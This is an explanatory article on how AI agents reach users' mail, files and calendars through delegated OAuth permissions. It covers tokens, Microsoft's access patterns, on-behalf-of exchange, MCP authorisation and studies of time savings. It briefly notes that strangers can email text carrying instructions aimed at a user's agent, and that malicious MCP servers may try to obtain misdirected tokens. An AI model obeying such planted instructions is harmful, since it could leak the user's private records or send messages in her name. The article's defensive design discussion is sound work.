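# AI agents that act with a user's delegated permissions, and the access they inherit

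## What is an agent that acts with delegated permissions?

An AI agent acts with delegated permissions when it uses a person's rights, with their approval, to access that person's mail, files or calendar, and has no such rights of its own. Suppose Ana, whose employer keeps its mail with Microsoft, asks an assistant to summarise this week's email. The assistant can open her messages only because she can open them herself and because she, or an administrator at her company, has allowed it to. According to Microsoft's developer guide *Understanding delegated access*, the request fails if either condition is not met.

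### The basic terms

Microsoft defines an agent as an application that pursues a goal by taking in its surroundings, making decisions and acting on them with the tools available to it. A tool is a function that the AI model can call, such as one that searches a mailbox or creates a calendar entry. An ordinary mail program also reads Ana's messages, but its developers decided in advance what each button does. Ana gives the assistant only a goal, and the model works out the steps. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) points out that different ways of reaching the same goal can involve different data. The assistant could work from subject lines, open every attachment, or send the text to an outside service for processing, and permission for one of these does not necessarily cover the others.

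Ana's instruction is also vaguer than a click on a button, which is clear and leaves a record. An agent has to infer how much authority its user meant to give it from a sentence, a forwarded thread or a scanned invoice. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online identity, describes this vagueness as a main reason why agents strain the existing rules.

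An *identity* is the record a computer system uses to recognise a person or a program. Ana has one in her company's directory, and an agent can have one too. *Authentication* establishes who is making a request, and *authorisation* determines what they may do. An agent complicates authentication because there are now two parties to check. South argues that a service must authenticate the agent, to confirm the software's identity, and must also authenticate the user and record which permissions the user means to delegate. IETF's *AI-Auth* (2026), a draft circulated through the body that publishes internet standards, also requires the user to delegate authority to the agent. It adds that the user's context should remain part of each authorisation decision and of the audit trail.

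The assistant proves its permission with an *access token*, a short-lived digital pass that it presents with each request. The rules for issuing and using these tokens come from OAuth, the standard that lets users give an application access to their data at a service without sharing their password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes the token as a string that denotes a specific scope and lifetime. A *scope* is a named permission. In Microsoft's system, for example, Mail.Read lets a program read a user's mail, but sending mail requires a separate scope. *Consent* is the recorded approval of the scopes an application requests. Ana would normally give it on a screen that lists the permissions and names the program's publisher, although only administrators can approve some of Microsoft's more powerful permissions.

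Consent differs from what Zhou and Zhang call an approval, which is the confirmation an assistant may request just before a sensitive step, such as sending a reply. They also distinguish an agent's tools from its authority. If the assistant has a function for sending messages but its token lacks the scope for sending, the mail service will reject the message.

### Microsoft's three access patterns

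Microsoft distinguishes three ways an agent can access content in Microsoft 365, its suite of office software. They differ in whose permissions apply and how long the access lasts.

| Pattern | Whose rights apply | Who gives permission | How long access lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting on behalf of a user | The user's | The user, or an administrator | For the request ("ephemeral/request-time") |
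| Acting as an application | The application's own | An administrator | Until an administrator withdraws it |
| Acting with a user identity of its own | Those of the agent's account | An administrator sets up the account; users then share content with it | Until someone revokes it, and growing with each share ("persistent, accumulative") |

Ana's assistant belongs in the top row. In an earlier version of the same guidance, Microsoft called this kind of agent an "assisted agent" and explained that it can see and do only what its user can. "Delegated access", "on-behalf-of" (often OBO) and "interactive agent" also refer to this arrangement.

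An agent acting as an application needs no signed-in user and can have far wider access than one with delegated permissions. In Microsoft's example, a program that holds Files.Read.All as a delegated permission can read only the files its user can open, while one that holds the application permission of the same name can read every file in the organisation. If Ana's company had built its email summariser this way, the program might be able to open her colleagues' mailboxes too, and only its own code would restrict it to hers. Microsoft describes this kind of access as "scoped via permissions", which refers to its breadth and sets no time limit. An administrator's grant ordinarily lasts until an administrator removes it.

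An agent with its own user identity resembles a new colleague. According to Microsoft's *Agent 365 Identity*, it can have a mailbox, join groups and appear in the organisation chart, though it cannot have a password. Microsoft intends these accounts for agents that must work as members of a team or need services open only to user accounts. The agent would see nothing in Ana's inbox unless she shared it. Copying the agent into a thread would give it the whole thread and its attachments, and in December it could still open a file that she shared in March. Other people who talk to the agent might then receive answers that draw on her material. Microsoft warned of this risk when it introduced the pattern.

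In May, a Microsoft employee answering a licensing question reduced the three patterns to two (Microsoft, 2026). An agent with delegated access works on behalf of a human, while one with own access has permissions not bound to any user. Own access includes both the application and the agent with a user account.

An agent that has its own identity may still use a person's access. Microsoft lets administrators assign rights directly to an agent identity, or lets a user delegate rights to it. Its 2026 announcement of Scout, an always-on assistant of the second kind, describes agents that have their own identity but act on the user's behalf, within permissions and policies that the user sets (reproduced in itelio's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*). Such identities are becoming common. Organisations registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365, Microsoft's product for managing them, between May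 and November 2026, and Microsoft has begun to give directory identities to agents from other vendors, including Google, Salesforce, OpenAI and Anthropic (Microsoft, 2026). A directory entry helps an administrator tell an agent from a person, but it does not determine whose rights the agent uses when it opens a mailbox.

Microsoft (2026) reports that teams consistently struggle to establish whether their agents are acting under their own identity, a user's delegated scope or a mixture of the two. One source of confusion is that the user whose rights apply may not be the user who is asking. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, the person who makes an agent can connect it to other services through their own account. Microsoft warns that everyone who uses the agent then works through its maker's access. If a colleague had built Ana's assistant this way, it would answer her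 question using access the colleague had delegated, and the answer might include things she has no right to see.

### Credentials, tokens and passwords

The assistant normally never sees Ana's password. Microsoft's earlier description of on-behalf-of agents could easily be misread to mean that the assistant logs in with it, because it says the agent "uses that user's credentials and permissions to access content".

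Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows* describes the order of events. Ana signs in to an ordinary application, such as a chat window, and the application obtains a token for her. It passes that token to the agent, which exchanges it for another token that the mail service accepts. The agent cannot ask for her password on a Microsoft sign-in page, because Microsoft does not let agents run interactive sign-ins.

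The word "credentials" can be confusing because it covers anything a program can present to prove its authority, including tokens. Hardt writes that the application receives "a different set of credentials than those of the resource owner", meaning the person whose data it is. He allows one exception, an OAuth 2.0 method in which the application takes the user's name and password, uses them for a single request and receives a token in return. Hardt limits this method to cases where the user has a high degree of trust in the application and no other method is available. An agent that used it would briefly handle the user's password.

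OAuth was created so that users could grant access with a token instead of a password. In the mid-2000s, many social networking sites offered to find a new member's friends by reading the address book in their webmail, and asked for the webmail password to do it. Techdirt's *Google Shores Up Email Security With Contacts API* (2008) gives an example of the danger, a site that was sending every user's login details to its author's personal Gmail account. Chris Messina, who started OAuth with Blaine Cook, Larry Halff and David Recordon, complained about the practice in *Public nuisance #1* (2007). In *Twitter and the Password Anti-Pattern*, he presented OAuth as a remedy that replaces the username and password with a token. According to InfoQ (2008), the OAuth discussion group formed in April 2007 and released version 1.0 of the standard on 4 December of that year.

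"The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework," edited by Hardt, opens by listing the problems with giving applications a user's password. Applications have to store the password, typically in readable form, and they get far more access than they need for as long as the password lasts. The user can't revoke one application's access without changing the password, which locks out all the others too. A break-in at any one application exposes everything the password protects. As an alternative, the document describes a woman who wants a printing service to print her photos from a photo-sharing site. She signs in with a server that the photo site trusts, and that server issues the printing service a token for the photos.

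Ana's case has the same four parties. Ana corresponds to the woman with the photographs, the assistant to the printing service, and the mail service to the photo site, while her company's sign-in system issues the token. South sees an agent that calls an outside service as another client application in this respect, so what people learned from securing earlier ones also applies to it. Unlike the assistant, though, the printing service had one predictable use for its token.

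### Two borderline cases

Ana might want her summary ready at eight each morning, so the assistant reads her mail while she sleeps. This is a common use. Microsoft (2026) lists daily summaries as one use for scheduled prompts in its Copilot assistant, and the University of Arkansas' *Microsoft 365 Copilot* page suggests that staff use them to summarise email. Is the agent still acting on Ana's behalf when she is not there?

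OAuth also lets an agent work while Ana is away. Along with the access token, an application can receive a *refresh token*, which lasts longer and lets it obtain new access tokens when the old ones expire. Microsoft supports refresh tokens for its agents so that they can work in the background "with user context". Jones, Nadalin and colleagues mention the absent user in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a later extension of the standard, as a case in which issuing a refresh token makes sense. An agent working in Ana's absence still holds a token issued for her and depends on her rights. If she loses access to a shared mailbox on Tuesday, Wednesday's summary should leave that mailbox out. This therefore counts as delegated access, although "request-time" is an awkward term when she may have typed the request months ago.

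Microsoft calls delegated access "usually a poor choice" for automation that must run without a signed-in user, but also recommends it, where possible, for data that belongs to a user. Its example of a background agent that should act as an application is one that summarises system events overnight. System events belong to nobody in particular, whereas Ana's mail is hers, and that difference seems a better reason for choosing between the patterns than the hour at which the agent runs. In March, a customer asked Microsoft (2026) about nearly this case, wanting to know exactly what makes an agent that keeps running after the prompt stop being on-behalf-of. One employee pointed to identity, authorisation context and how the agent carries out its actions. Another replied that autonomous agents "aren't tied to a user's ID". Neither employee mentioned whether the user is present.

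The other hard case is an agent that works through the screen. Ana has signed in to her webmail, and the assistant takes over the browser, scrolls through the inbox and clicks on messages. It acts for her and can reach only what she can, so in everyday speech she has delegated the job. But she has not consented to any scopes, and the mail service has not issued the agent a token. The service attributes every click in Ana's open session to her. South gives OpenAI's Operator as an example and concludes that such agents impersonate the user and bypass the controls that govern access through programming interfaces.

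Jones and colleagues use the technical term *impersonation* for an arrangement in which one party receives another's rights and the service cannot tell the two apart. Under delegation, the agent keeps a separate identity, and everyone understands that it represents someone else. *AI Identity* (2026) notes that an agent with a token can also impersonate, for instance by presenting the user's own token unchanged. The token may still limit what the agent can do and for how long. The browser agent has no such limit. It can use anything the page offers Ana, including the button that deletes a message and the form that forwards her mail elsewhere. The browser agent's access is not delegated access in the strict sense, which requires both a user to act for and consent to particular permissions.

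## What do people use these agents for?

People use agents with delegated access mainly for office chores, such as reading and sorting mail, drafting replies, finding documents and arranging meetings. These tasks need different permissions, and some mistakes are much easier to correct than others.

### Common tasks and the permissions they need

*The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) sorts requests to an agent from the AI search company Perplexity into 90 tasks. The email tasks are searching, summarising, writing, sending, and deleting or unsubscribing. The calendar tasks include checking when someone is free and creating events. One request can involve several tasks. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks to unsubscribe from all promotional email that arrives more than twice a month, so the agent has to search the mailbox for those senders and then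 unsubscribe from them.

Ana's weekly summary needs only permission to read her mail. If she asks the assistant to prepare her for a meeting, it might check the calendar entry to see who is coming, search for recent messages from those people and open the files they mention. It would still change nothing, but it would read her calendar and files as well as her mail.

The table gives the least permission that each task requires. Mail services often bundle permissions together, so an agent may hold more than this.

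| Task | Least permission | Can the user undo the effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise a thread or inbox | Read mail | Nothing in the mailbox changes |
| Find a file | Read files | Nothing changes |
| Prepare for a meeting | Read calendar, mail and files | Nothing changes |
| Label or file messages | Read mail; change labels or folders | Yes, if the user notices the mistake |
| Draft a reply for the user to send | Read mail; create drafts | Yes, by deleting the draft |
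| Schedule a meeting | Read calendar; create events and invite guests | Partly: the user can cancel, but guests have seen the invitation |
| Delete messages | Read and delete mail | Usually, until the service empties the bin |
| Send a reply without review | Read and send mail | No, once it reaches the recipient |
| Share a file | Find the file; change who can open it | Partly: the user can withdraw access, but not copies |

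A task that only involves reading can still go wrong. If the assistant leaves an important message out of its summary, Ana may miss a deadline. The technology writer M.G. Siegler, in *Blame My AI Agent* (2026), jokes that people will soon excuse an unanswered email by saying their agent didn't flag it. Ana also can't take back text that the assistant has sent to an AI company's servers.

Ana can delete a bad draft, but she usually can't take back a message the agent has sent. Some mail services let the sender cancel a message for a few seconds, which doesn't help if the agent sends it while she is asleep. Automatic filing is easier to reverse if she notices that a message is missing. She may not notice, because she gave the agent this job to avoid looking through the inbox herself.

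### What the assistants could do in 2026

In May 2026, Google began a public preview of agent tools for Workspace, its office software suite. It provides them through an *MCP server*, a service that offers tools to AI agents using the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to data and software. Google's announcement, *New* (2026), lists tools for searching Gmail and drafting messages, finding free times and managing events in Calendar, and fetching and uploading files in Drive. Agents can also manage permissions in Drive, which is how users share files. The Gmail entry mentions drafting and "read/write capabilities" but, unlike the Google Chat entry, doesn't mention sending.

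Microsoft 365 Copilot could already do much of the reading and drafting in 2023 and 2024. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) describes the version that large firms were using then. In Outlook, Microsoft's mail program, it could summarise email chains, flag messages that needed a response, answer questions about their contents and write drafts on request. In Teams, it could summarise video meetings and list follow-up items. Copilot works with delegated access, according to *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), the Government Digital Service's report on a trial in the British civil service.

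By late 2026, some people were leaving assistants to monitor their inboxes. Siegler was comparing Meta's Muse, OpenAI's ChatGPT Dots and Anthropic's Claude Duet, and each gave him a morning summary of important messages. He also set up a page in Muse with a running checklist of emails to answer, and Muse, unprompted, added the replies he was still waiting for. He checked the inbox himself at first, but after a few months he was comfortable leaving it to the agents. TechRadar's *'I closed my inbox and waited to see how the afternoon went'* describes how another writer gave ChatGPT permission to watch a Gmail inbox and then stopped checking it.

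Siegler doesn't let the agents write for him. They draft replies without being asked, and he always rejects the drafts because he wants to know what the agents are telling people in his name and finds reviewing the drafts tedious. Egbon (2026), in *Claude Can Help Manage Your Email Inbox*, similarly considers it helpful to give Claude inbox access, but warns against letting it send messages without the user's approval.

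### How often people ask for help with email

Yang and colleagues studied the agent built into Comet, Perplexity's web browser. They took a random sample of 100,000 people who used the agent between July and October 2025 and classified all their requests. Email services accounted for 11.2% of the requests, just behind the 12.0% for Google Docs, Sheets, Slides and Forms combined. Personal requests made up 55% of the total, and email was the most common setting for them. Searching was the most common email task, but it appeared in only 49% of email requests.

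Five of the six authors worked for Perplexity, and Comet was so new that its users were early adopters. The agent works through the user's browser, so many of these requests probably didn't involve delegated access in the strict sense. The figures are therefore better evidence of what people want from an agent than of how they authorise one.

Researchers know less about agents that connect to services directly. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 MCP tools, reviews earlier research and finds little evidence on the prevalence of agents with tools for taking action. These agents seem to be concentrated in computer-based work.

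Programming has received more attention, but the findings may not carry over to email. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) examines Codex, which OpenAI originally designed for software development and now presents as a platform for coding and other work. The study notes that AI output is comparatively easy to check in software development. A programmer can run the code to see whether it works, but Ana would have to read the emails to find out whether a summary has missed something important.

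### Measured time savings

The strongest evidence that an assistant saves time on email comes from a randomised trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot. Dillon and colleagues followed 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024, about half of whom were randomly assigned access. The researchers measured time from activity logs in Microsoft's software rather than from the workers' own estimates.

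Before the trial, the average worker spent 11.7 hours a week on email. Access to Copilot reduced this by 1.3 hours on average, including people who rarely or never used it. Among those who used it in at least half the weeks, the researchers estimate a reduction of 3.6 hours, or 31%. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a companion report on the experiment, gives a smaller saving of half an hour a week for reading email.

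The workers replied to about as many conversations as before and took no longer to do so, so they don't seem to have saved time by neglecting their mail. They also spent less time on email outside working hours. Time in meetings didn't change, although workers used Copilot more in Teams than in any other program. Dillon and colleagues suggest that workers can change how they handle email on their own, but need their colleagues' agreement to change meetings.

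The researchers could not see the content of anyone's work, so they could not judge the quality of the emails. They started counting email time when a worker opened a message in Outlook, which may have excluded time spent asking about mail in Copilot's separate chat. Three of the paper's four authors worked at Microsoft.

None of the Outlook features that Dillon and colleagues list could send a message without the worker. The time saved therefore came from an assistant that summarised, flagged and drafted, which suggests that people can get much of the benefit without giving an assistant permission to send. The trial can't show how much more time people would save by letting an agent send replies unreviewed, or how much they would lose dealing with its mistakes. It also predates the assistants that Siegler uses.

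### Self-reported time savings

The British government's trials relied mainly on people's own estimates. The Government Digital Service gave Copilot to 20,000 staff in the last three months of 2024. The 7,115 who answered its survey reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. They chose from ranges between "none or less than 5 minutes" and "more than an hour", and the analysts calculated the average from the middle of each range. The trial had no comparison group.

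That estimate is plausible given the measured results. Dillon and colleagues found that email time fell by about 15 minutes a day for everyone with access and 43 minutes a day for regular users, assuming a five-day week. But the civil servants estimated their savings from all uses of Copilot, including writing documents and summarising meetings.

*The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), by the Department for Business and Trade, compared staff's estimates of the time Copilot saved with observed work. The 300 staff who kept diaries of the tasks they did with Copilot estimated that it saved them 0.2 hours (12 minutes) per email. When evaluators watched people write emails, those with Copilot took 7 minutes 30 seconds and those without it took 7 minutes 43 seconds. The emails written with Copilot scored higher for quality, at 4.7 out of 5 against 3.5. Only 11 people took part in the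 observed sessions, which covered four kinds of task, so the comparison is weak evidence.

The time savings estimated from the diaries also depend on what counts as a saving. At first, scheduling appeared to take the same time with Copilot as without it. When the evaluators counted time as lost if a person had discarded the result or had done the task only because Copilot was available, scheduling took 36 minutes longer, although this estimate rests on just 14 cases. The Government Digital Service, which made no such adjustment, reported a saving of 9 minutes for scheduling meetings. The Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence that the time savings increased productivity, but it had not designed the evaluation mainly to test this.

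The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) surveyed 1,716 Copilot users and a comparison group of 2,535 other staff, then adjusted for differences in their jobs, backgrounds and attitudes to AI. It estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks, with one of the largest savings, 25 minutes, in writing emails. The comparison group makes this a better design than a survey of users alone, but the times were still self-reported. The licences also went to volunteers and people nominated by colleagues, who may have differed from other staff in ways the adjustment missed.

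People can misjudge their own speed in either direction. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes a trial in which software developers believed AI had cut their working time by 20%, when it had increased that time by 19%. In another experiment, participants underestimated how much faster they had become. Both results are about programming, but they are a reason to prefer the activity logs to the surveys.

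More recent figures suggest the benefits are very uneven. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 20,275 American workers in the summer of 2026. A third said AI saved them at least an hour a week. The 9% who reported saving eight hours or more accounted for over half of all the hours saved. The survey covered every use of AI at work, including chatbots with no access to users' email.

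### Why email is the central case

People in the Copilot trial spent more than a quarter of a typical working week on email, so it is an obvious job to hand over. It is also unusually sensitive. Ana's mailbox may hold contracts, payslips, medical appointments and links for resetting her passwords at other services. She probably never chose to gather these records in one place, but an assistant with permission to read all her mail can search them in seconds.

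Anyone who knows Ana's address can also email her text that her assistant may read, and that text might include instructions meant for the agent. Her file storage may hold equally private records, but outsiders usually can't add documents there without being given access. They may be able to send her calendar invitations, but a calendar usually reveals less about her than years of email.

An agent that can both read and send email can also copy information from an old message into a new one and send it to anyone with an address. The recipient will see Ana's name and may reasonably treat any promise in it as her decision. If the agent can draft replies but not send them, it can still read the private records and the stranger's text, but Ana has a chance to stop the reply before it goes out.

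## How does an agent get from the user's consent to the user's mailbox?

An agent reaches a user's mailbox through a sign-in system that checks who the user is, records what the user approves and issues a token that the mail service accepts. In the simplest arrangement, the agent is the application that Ana connects to her mail. Many agents instead run behind another application or use an MCP server, and these arrangements usually need more than one token.

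### Signing in and collecting the tokens

When the user is present, applications normally get tokens through OAuth's *authorisation code flow*. Microsoft's *Get access on behalf of a user* describes this flow for a program that reads mail, as Ana's assistant does.

The assistant's developer first has to register it with Microsoft. Registration gives the assistant a public application ID and a secret, which serves as its own password. The developer also registers a redirect address, the page Microsoft sends users back to after they sign in.

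When Ana clicks a button to connect her mailbox, the assistant sends her browser to Microsoft's sign-in page. The link includes the application ID, the redirect address, a random value and the scopes the assistant requests. For a weekly summary, these might be User.Read for her basic profile, Mail.Read for her messages, and offline_access, which lets the assistant get a refresh token. Ana enters her password on Microsoft's page. She then sees the consent screen, unless she or an administrator has already approved those scopes.

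If Ana agrees, Microsoft sends her browser back to the redirect address with an *authorisation code*. The assistant checks that the random value has come back unchanged, to help detect a forged response. The code doesn't give the assistant access to her mailbox. It typically expires after about ten minutes, and Microsoft returns an error if an application tries to redeem it twice.

The assistant's server now contacts Microsoft directly and exchanges the code for tokens. It also has to supply the secret, because the code travelled through Ana's browser in a web address and someone might have intercepted it. An app installed on a phone can't reliably keep a secret, so it can use PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange) instead. The app generates a random value for each sign-in, sends a scrambled version with the first request, and reveals the original only when it redeems the code. Someone who has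 intercepted only the code can't redeem it without the original value.

In Microsoft's example, the resulting access token lasts a little over an hour (3,736 seconds). The assistant attaches the token to each request it sends to Microsoft Graph, the interface programs use to reach mail and other Microsoft 365 data. Microsoft issues only *bearer* tokens, which work for whoever presents them.

By eight the next morning, that token has expired and Ana is still asleep. The assistant sends Microsoft its refresh token and its secret, and receives a new access token and a replacement refresh token. The assistant can request the same scopes as before or fewer, but it can't add permission to send mail without consent from Ana or an administrator.

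| Party | What it receives | What it checks | What it never receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-in system | Ana's password, the assistant's ID and secret, the requested scopes | Ana's identity, her consent, the redirect address, the code | Her messages |
| Assistant | The code, both tokens, then her messages | That the random value matches | Her password |
| Mail service | The access token and a request for particular messages | That the token is valid and covers the request, and that Ana may open the messages | Her password, the refresh token |

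None of these steps requires the assistant to pass on Ana's instruction. She asked for a summary of this week's email, but the sign-in system recorded only that the assistant may read her mail. The same token would also let the assistant retrieve messages from ten years ago.

### Adding a service in the middle

Now suppose the agent runs on a separate server behind a chat window. The chat application's token for Ana is meant for that server, so the agent has to use an *on-behalf-of exchange* to swap it for one that the mail service will accept.

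Microsoft calls the two tokens A and B. The chat application sends token A to the agent's server. The server forwards token A to the sign-in system, along with its own secret or certificate, and requests access to the mail service. The sign-in system confirms that token A was issued for this server and that the server's credentials are genuine. It then issues token B, which the agent presents to the mail service. Someone who stole token A couldn't exchange it for token B without the server's credentials.

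Token B carries only delegated scopes. If the agent's server has broad permissions of its own, the token doesn't include them, so Ana can't use the agent to get to files she doesn't have access to.

The agent's server can't show Ana a consent screen, so she has to consent earlier. When she signs in to the chat application, a combined consent screen can list the permissions that both the application and the agent need. An administrator can also consent for the whole organisation. A service can preauthorise particular applications for certain scopes, in which case Ana sees no prompt.

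Ana's company might require a second proof of identity, such as a code from her phone, before anyone can read mail. In that case, the sign-in system refuses the exchange and returns an error. The agent's server should pass the error back to the chat application so that Ana can complete the check. If she is asleep, the agent has to wait until she completes it.

Microsoft's exchange works much like part of the OAuth token exchange standard but isn't itself a standard (damienbod, 2025, *ASP.NET Core delegated Microsoft OBO access token management (Entra only)*). Other companies have their own versions. Auth0, which sells identity software, offers one that keeps the user's identity in the new token and records the services involved.

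### What the token contains

Many access tokens are JSON Web Tokens, a format that stores information in named fields called claims. This is a simplified token for Ana's Monday summary, based on a sample in Senarath and Dissanayaka (2025), in *OAuth 2.0 Extension*:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://signin.example",
  "sub": "ana",
  "azp": "chat-window",
  "act": { "sub": "mail-assistant" },
  "aud": "https://mail.example",
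  "scope": "Mail.Read",
  "exp": 1796634000
}
```

| Field | Meaning | In Ana's token |
|---|---|---|
| iss | The issuer | Her company's sign-in system |
| sub | The subject, whose rights apply | Ana |
| azp | The authorised party, the application that obtained the token | The chat window |
| act | The actor, who is using those rights | The mail assistant |
| aud | The audience, the service that should accept the token | The mail service |
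| scope | The permissions | Reading mail |
| exp | The expiry time, in seconds since the start of 1970 | 9:00 UTC on 7 December 2026 |

The mail service should reject the token if its audience is another service or it has expired. The mail service also needs to check the issuer's digital signature, since otherwise anyone could write a token with Ana's name in it. The assistant doesn't need to read the token. Microsoft tells applications that use agent identities to treat their tokens as opaque and leave the parsing to the service that receives them.

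Microsoft's tokens use slightly different fields. In a token for one of its agents, azp identifies the agent and oid identifies the user. Other fields describe what kind of entity each one is, so a service can tell an agent from an ordinary application.

### Delegation and impersonation

The token above is an example of delegation because it names both Ana and the agent. If it named only Ana, the agent would be impersonating her. Jones and colleagues show how the token request can determine whether the result is delegation or impersonation.

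An application that requests a token exchange must supply a *subject token*, which represents the user. It may also supply an *actor token*, which represents the party that will act for the user. If it supplies only a subject token, the standard doesn't allow delegation, and the new token lets the application impersonate the user. Supplying both tokens makes delegation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because the sign-in system decides whether the new token identifies both parties.

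The user's original token can also contain a field called may_act, which identifies a party allowed to act for the user. If this field in Ana's token identifies the mail assistant, the sign-in system can refuse a request from any other agent.

Experts differ on how a token should identify the agent. South counts a token as delegated if the agent appears in either act or azp. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, a draft submitted to the IETF, wants the token to state separately the application's registration, the person who gives authority, and the actor who uses it. This matters when several agents share one registration. If Ana's chat window offers a mail assistant and a travel assistant, a token that names only the chat window doesn't show which of them opened her mail. If each agent has its own registration, azp can be enough.

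### Microsoft's version for agents

Microsoft's identity service, Entra, gives each agent its own entry and keeps the agent's credentials and permissions in separate records. An *agent identity blueprint* is a template for one kind of agent, such as a sales assistant, and holds the credentials. An *agent identity* represents a particular agent made from that template. It holds the permissions, although it can inherit them from the blueprint.

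An organisation can therefore run many agents without giving each one a secret to protect. According to Microsoft, administrators can also use the blueprint to apply a policy to every agent of that kind or disable them all. The blueprint's credential can be a secret, a certificate or a *managed identity*, which Microsoft's cloud maintains automatically. Microsoft advises against secrets for agents in real use.

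Ana's request then takes five steps:

1. Ana signs in to the chat window, which receives a token for her. Microsoft labels this token Tc, and its audience is the blueprint.
2. The chat window sends Tc to the agent's server.
3. The server presents the blueprint's credential and specifies which agent identity it wants to use. Entra returns a token labelled T1.
4. The agent identity presents both tokens and asks for access to the mail service.
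5. Entra confirms that Tc was meant for the blueprint, and that T1 belongs to that blueprint and to the agent making the request. It then issues a token for the mail service.

Tc identifies Ana and T1 identifies the agent. The agent needs both to obtain the final token. If the chat window sends a token meant for Microsoft Graph instead of Tc, Entra rejects it.

Microsoft uses "impersonation" here to mean that a blueprint takes on the identity of one of its agents. As Jones and colleagues use the terms, the result is closer to delegation, because the final token identifies both Ana and the agent.

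An agent identity can't ask Ana for consent. If it tries to open an interactive consent page, Entra returns an error. *Agent On Behalf Of Oauth Flow*, a log of changes to Microsoft's guidance, records the addition of this rule. Developers must instead list the permissions on the blueprint and make sure an administrator has consented to them. Agent identities made from the blueprint then inherit those permissions, but only within the same organisation.

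Ana's company could therefore approve Mail.Read once and create a mail agent for each employee without showing any of them a consent screen. The administrator's approval alone doesn't give an agent access to Ana's mailbox, because the exchange still requires a token for her.

### How MCP servers use OAuth

An agent may also reach Ana's mail through a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server that offers a tool such as "search messages". According to South, MCP's original design didn't include authentication. The March 2025 change log (Model Context Protocol, 2025) lists a new authorisation framework based on OAuth 2.1, a stricter version of OAuth. *AI Identity* explains that this version requires PKCE and prohibits the method in which an application handles the user's password.

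Suppose Ana's assistant calls the MCP server for the first time without a token. The server refuses the request, and the assistant looks up a document that the server must publish. The document identifies the sign-in system that issues tokens for the server. The assistant sends Ana there, and she goes through the same code flow as before.

The assistant must also state which MCP server the token is for, both when it sends Ana to sign in and when it redeems the code. The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification calls this the resource parameter. The Model Context Protocol (2025) change log for June says the rule is meant to stop malicious servers from obtaining access tokens. Otherwise, a malicious server could try to make the assistant request a token that works elsewhere. If the token names the malicious server as its audience, honest servers can reject it.

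The assistant should begin with few permissions. Under a draft of the Model Context Protocol specification, it should request the scopes that the server listed in its refusal. If the refusal listed none, the assistant requests the scopes in the server's published document, which should cover only basic functions. When a later task needs more, the server refuses the request and the assistant asks Ana for the extra permission.

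An MCP server also has to know which application is asking for access. The early solution let any application register itself automatically. South warns that this creates large numbers of anonymous clients with no link to an accountable developer. The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification from November instead recommends that an application publish a description of itself at a web address that the sign-in system can check. According to Sage IT, a technology vendor, the revision of July 2026 discourages automatic registration but keeps it for older software.

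The July revision also removed the opening handshake between an application and a server. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) change log, every request now includes the protocol version and a list of the application's capabilities.

These rules cover only the assistant's access to the MCP server, which needs a separate token to reach Ana's mailbox. South found in 2025 that developers often wrote their own solutions for this step. An on-behalf-of exchange works if the same sign-in system covers both services. Auth0 recommends its exchange for a company's own services. For outside services, it offers a *token vault*, which stores the user's credentials and supplies access when the agent needs it. *AI Identity* describes a version in which the agent receives only a reference to the stored credential, so a thief who copies the reference does not get a usable credential.

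Alternatively, the MCP server can send Ana's browser to the outside service's own consent page. South notes that this keeps her credentials away from the assistant. Ana may then have to consent twice, once for the MCP server and once for her mail.

*AI Identity* criticises MCP for giving an agent access to every tool on a server once it has signed in. Requesting scopes step by step can reduce the problem if the server's developers give sensitive tools their own scopes. *AI Identity* also objects that a tool call contains no verifiable link to the consent that justified it. The mail service may be able to verify that the MCP server has permission to search Ana's messages, but it can't confirm that this particular search was part of her request.

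### Naming the agent on the consent screen

An ordinary consent screen names the application that wants access. If Ana's chat window offers several agents, she may approve the chat window without learning which agent will read her mail. Senarath and Dissanayaka of WSO2, an identity software company, proposed an OAuth extension to fix this.

They argue that the existing standards don't cover this case. The code flow includes a step for Ana's consent but doesn't identify the agent separately. Token exchange can identify an agent, but it takes place between servers and has no step in which Ana approves that agent. It also doesn't specify how the application obtained her token.

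Their extension adds two pieces of information to the code flow. When the chat window sends Ana to sign in, it includes a *requested_actor*, the identifier of the agent requesting access. The consent screen can then show the chat window, the agent and the scopes. If Ana agrees, the sign-in system ties the code to Ana, the chat window and the agent.

The chat window then redeems the code and includes an `actor_token`, which proves the agent's identity. The sign-in system checks that this is the agent Ana approved and rejects the exchange if it isn't. The resulting access token lists Ana in its `sub` field and the agent in its `act` field.

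The process can begin when the mail service refuses a request, so Ana might see the consent screen only when an agent needs her mail. Under the draft, the sign-in system "may" display this screen and the screen "should" identify the agent, so she isn't guaranteed to see the agent's name. Even if she does, she would learn little about what the agent plans to do from a name such as "mail-assistant".

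The proposal never became a standard. Its public history lists revisions in May and August 2025. It expired on 26 February 2026, and according to its IETF page, none of the organisation's publication streams had taken it up. Anyone can submit an individual draft, and each version lapses after six months unless it is replaced. South had cited the proposal in October 2025 as an example of true on-behalf-of access.

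Others have continued this work. McGuinness's draft from April 2026 proposes a common way to write the act field, because companies now represent agents differently and their systems can't always interpret each other's tokens. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, July 2026) proposes combining several OAuth extensions to cover evidence of consent and delegation through several agents. Its authors work for Alibaba, Cisco and Okta. These are also individual drafts, so developers can't yet assume that other companies will follow them.

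### When one agent calls another

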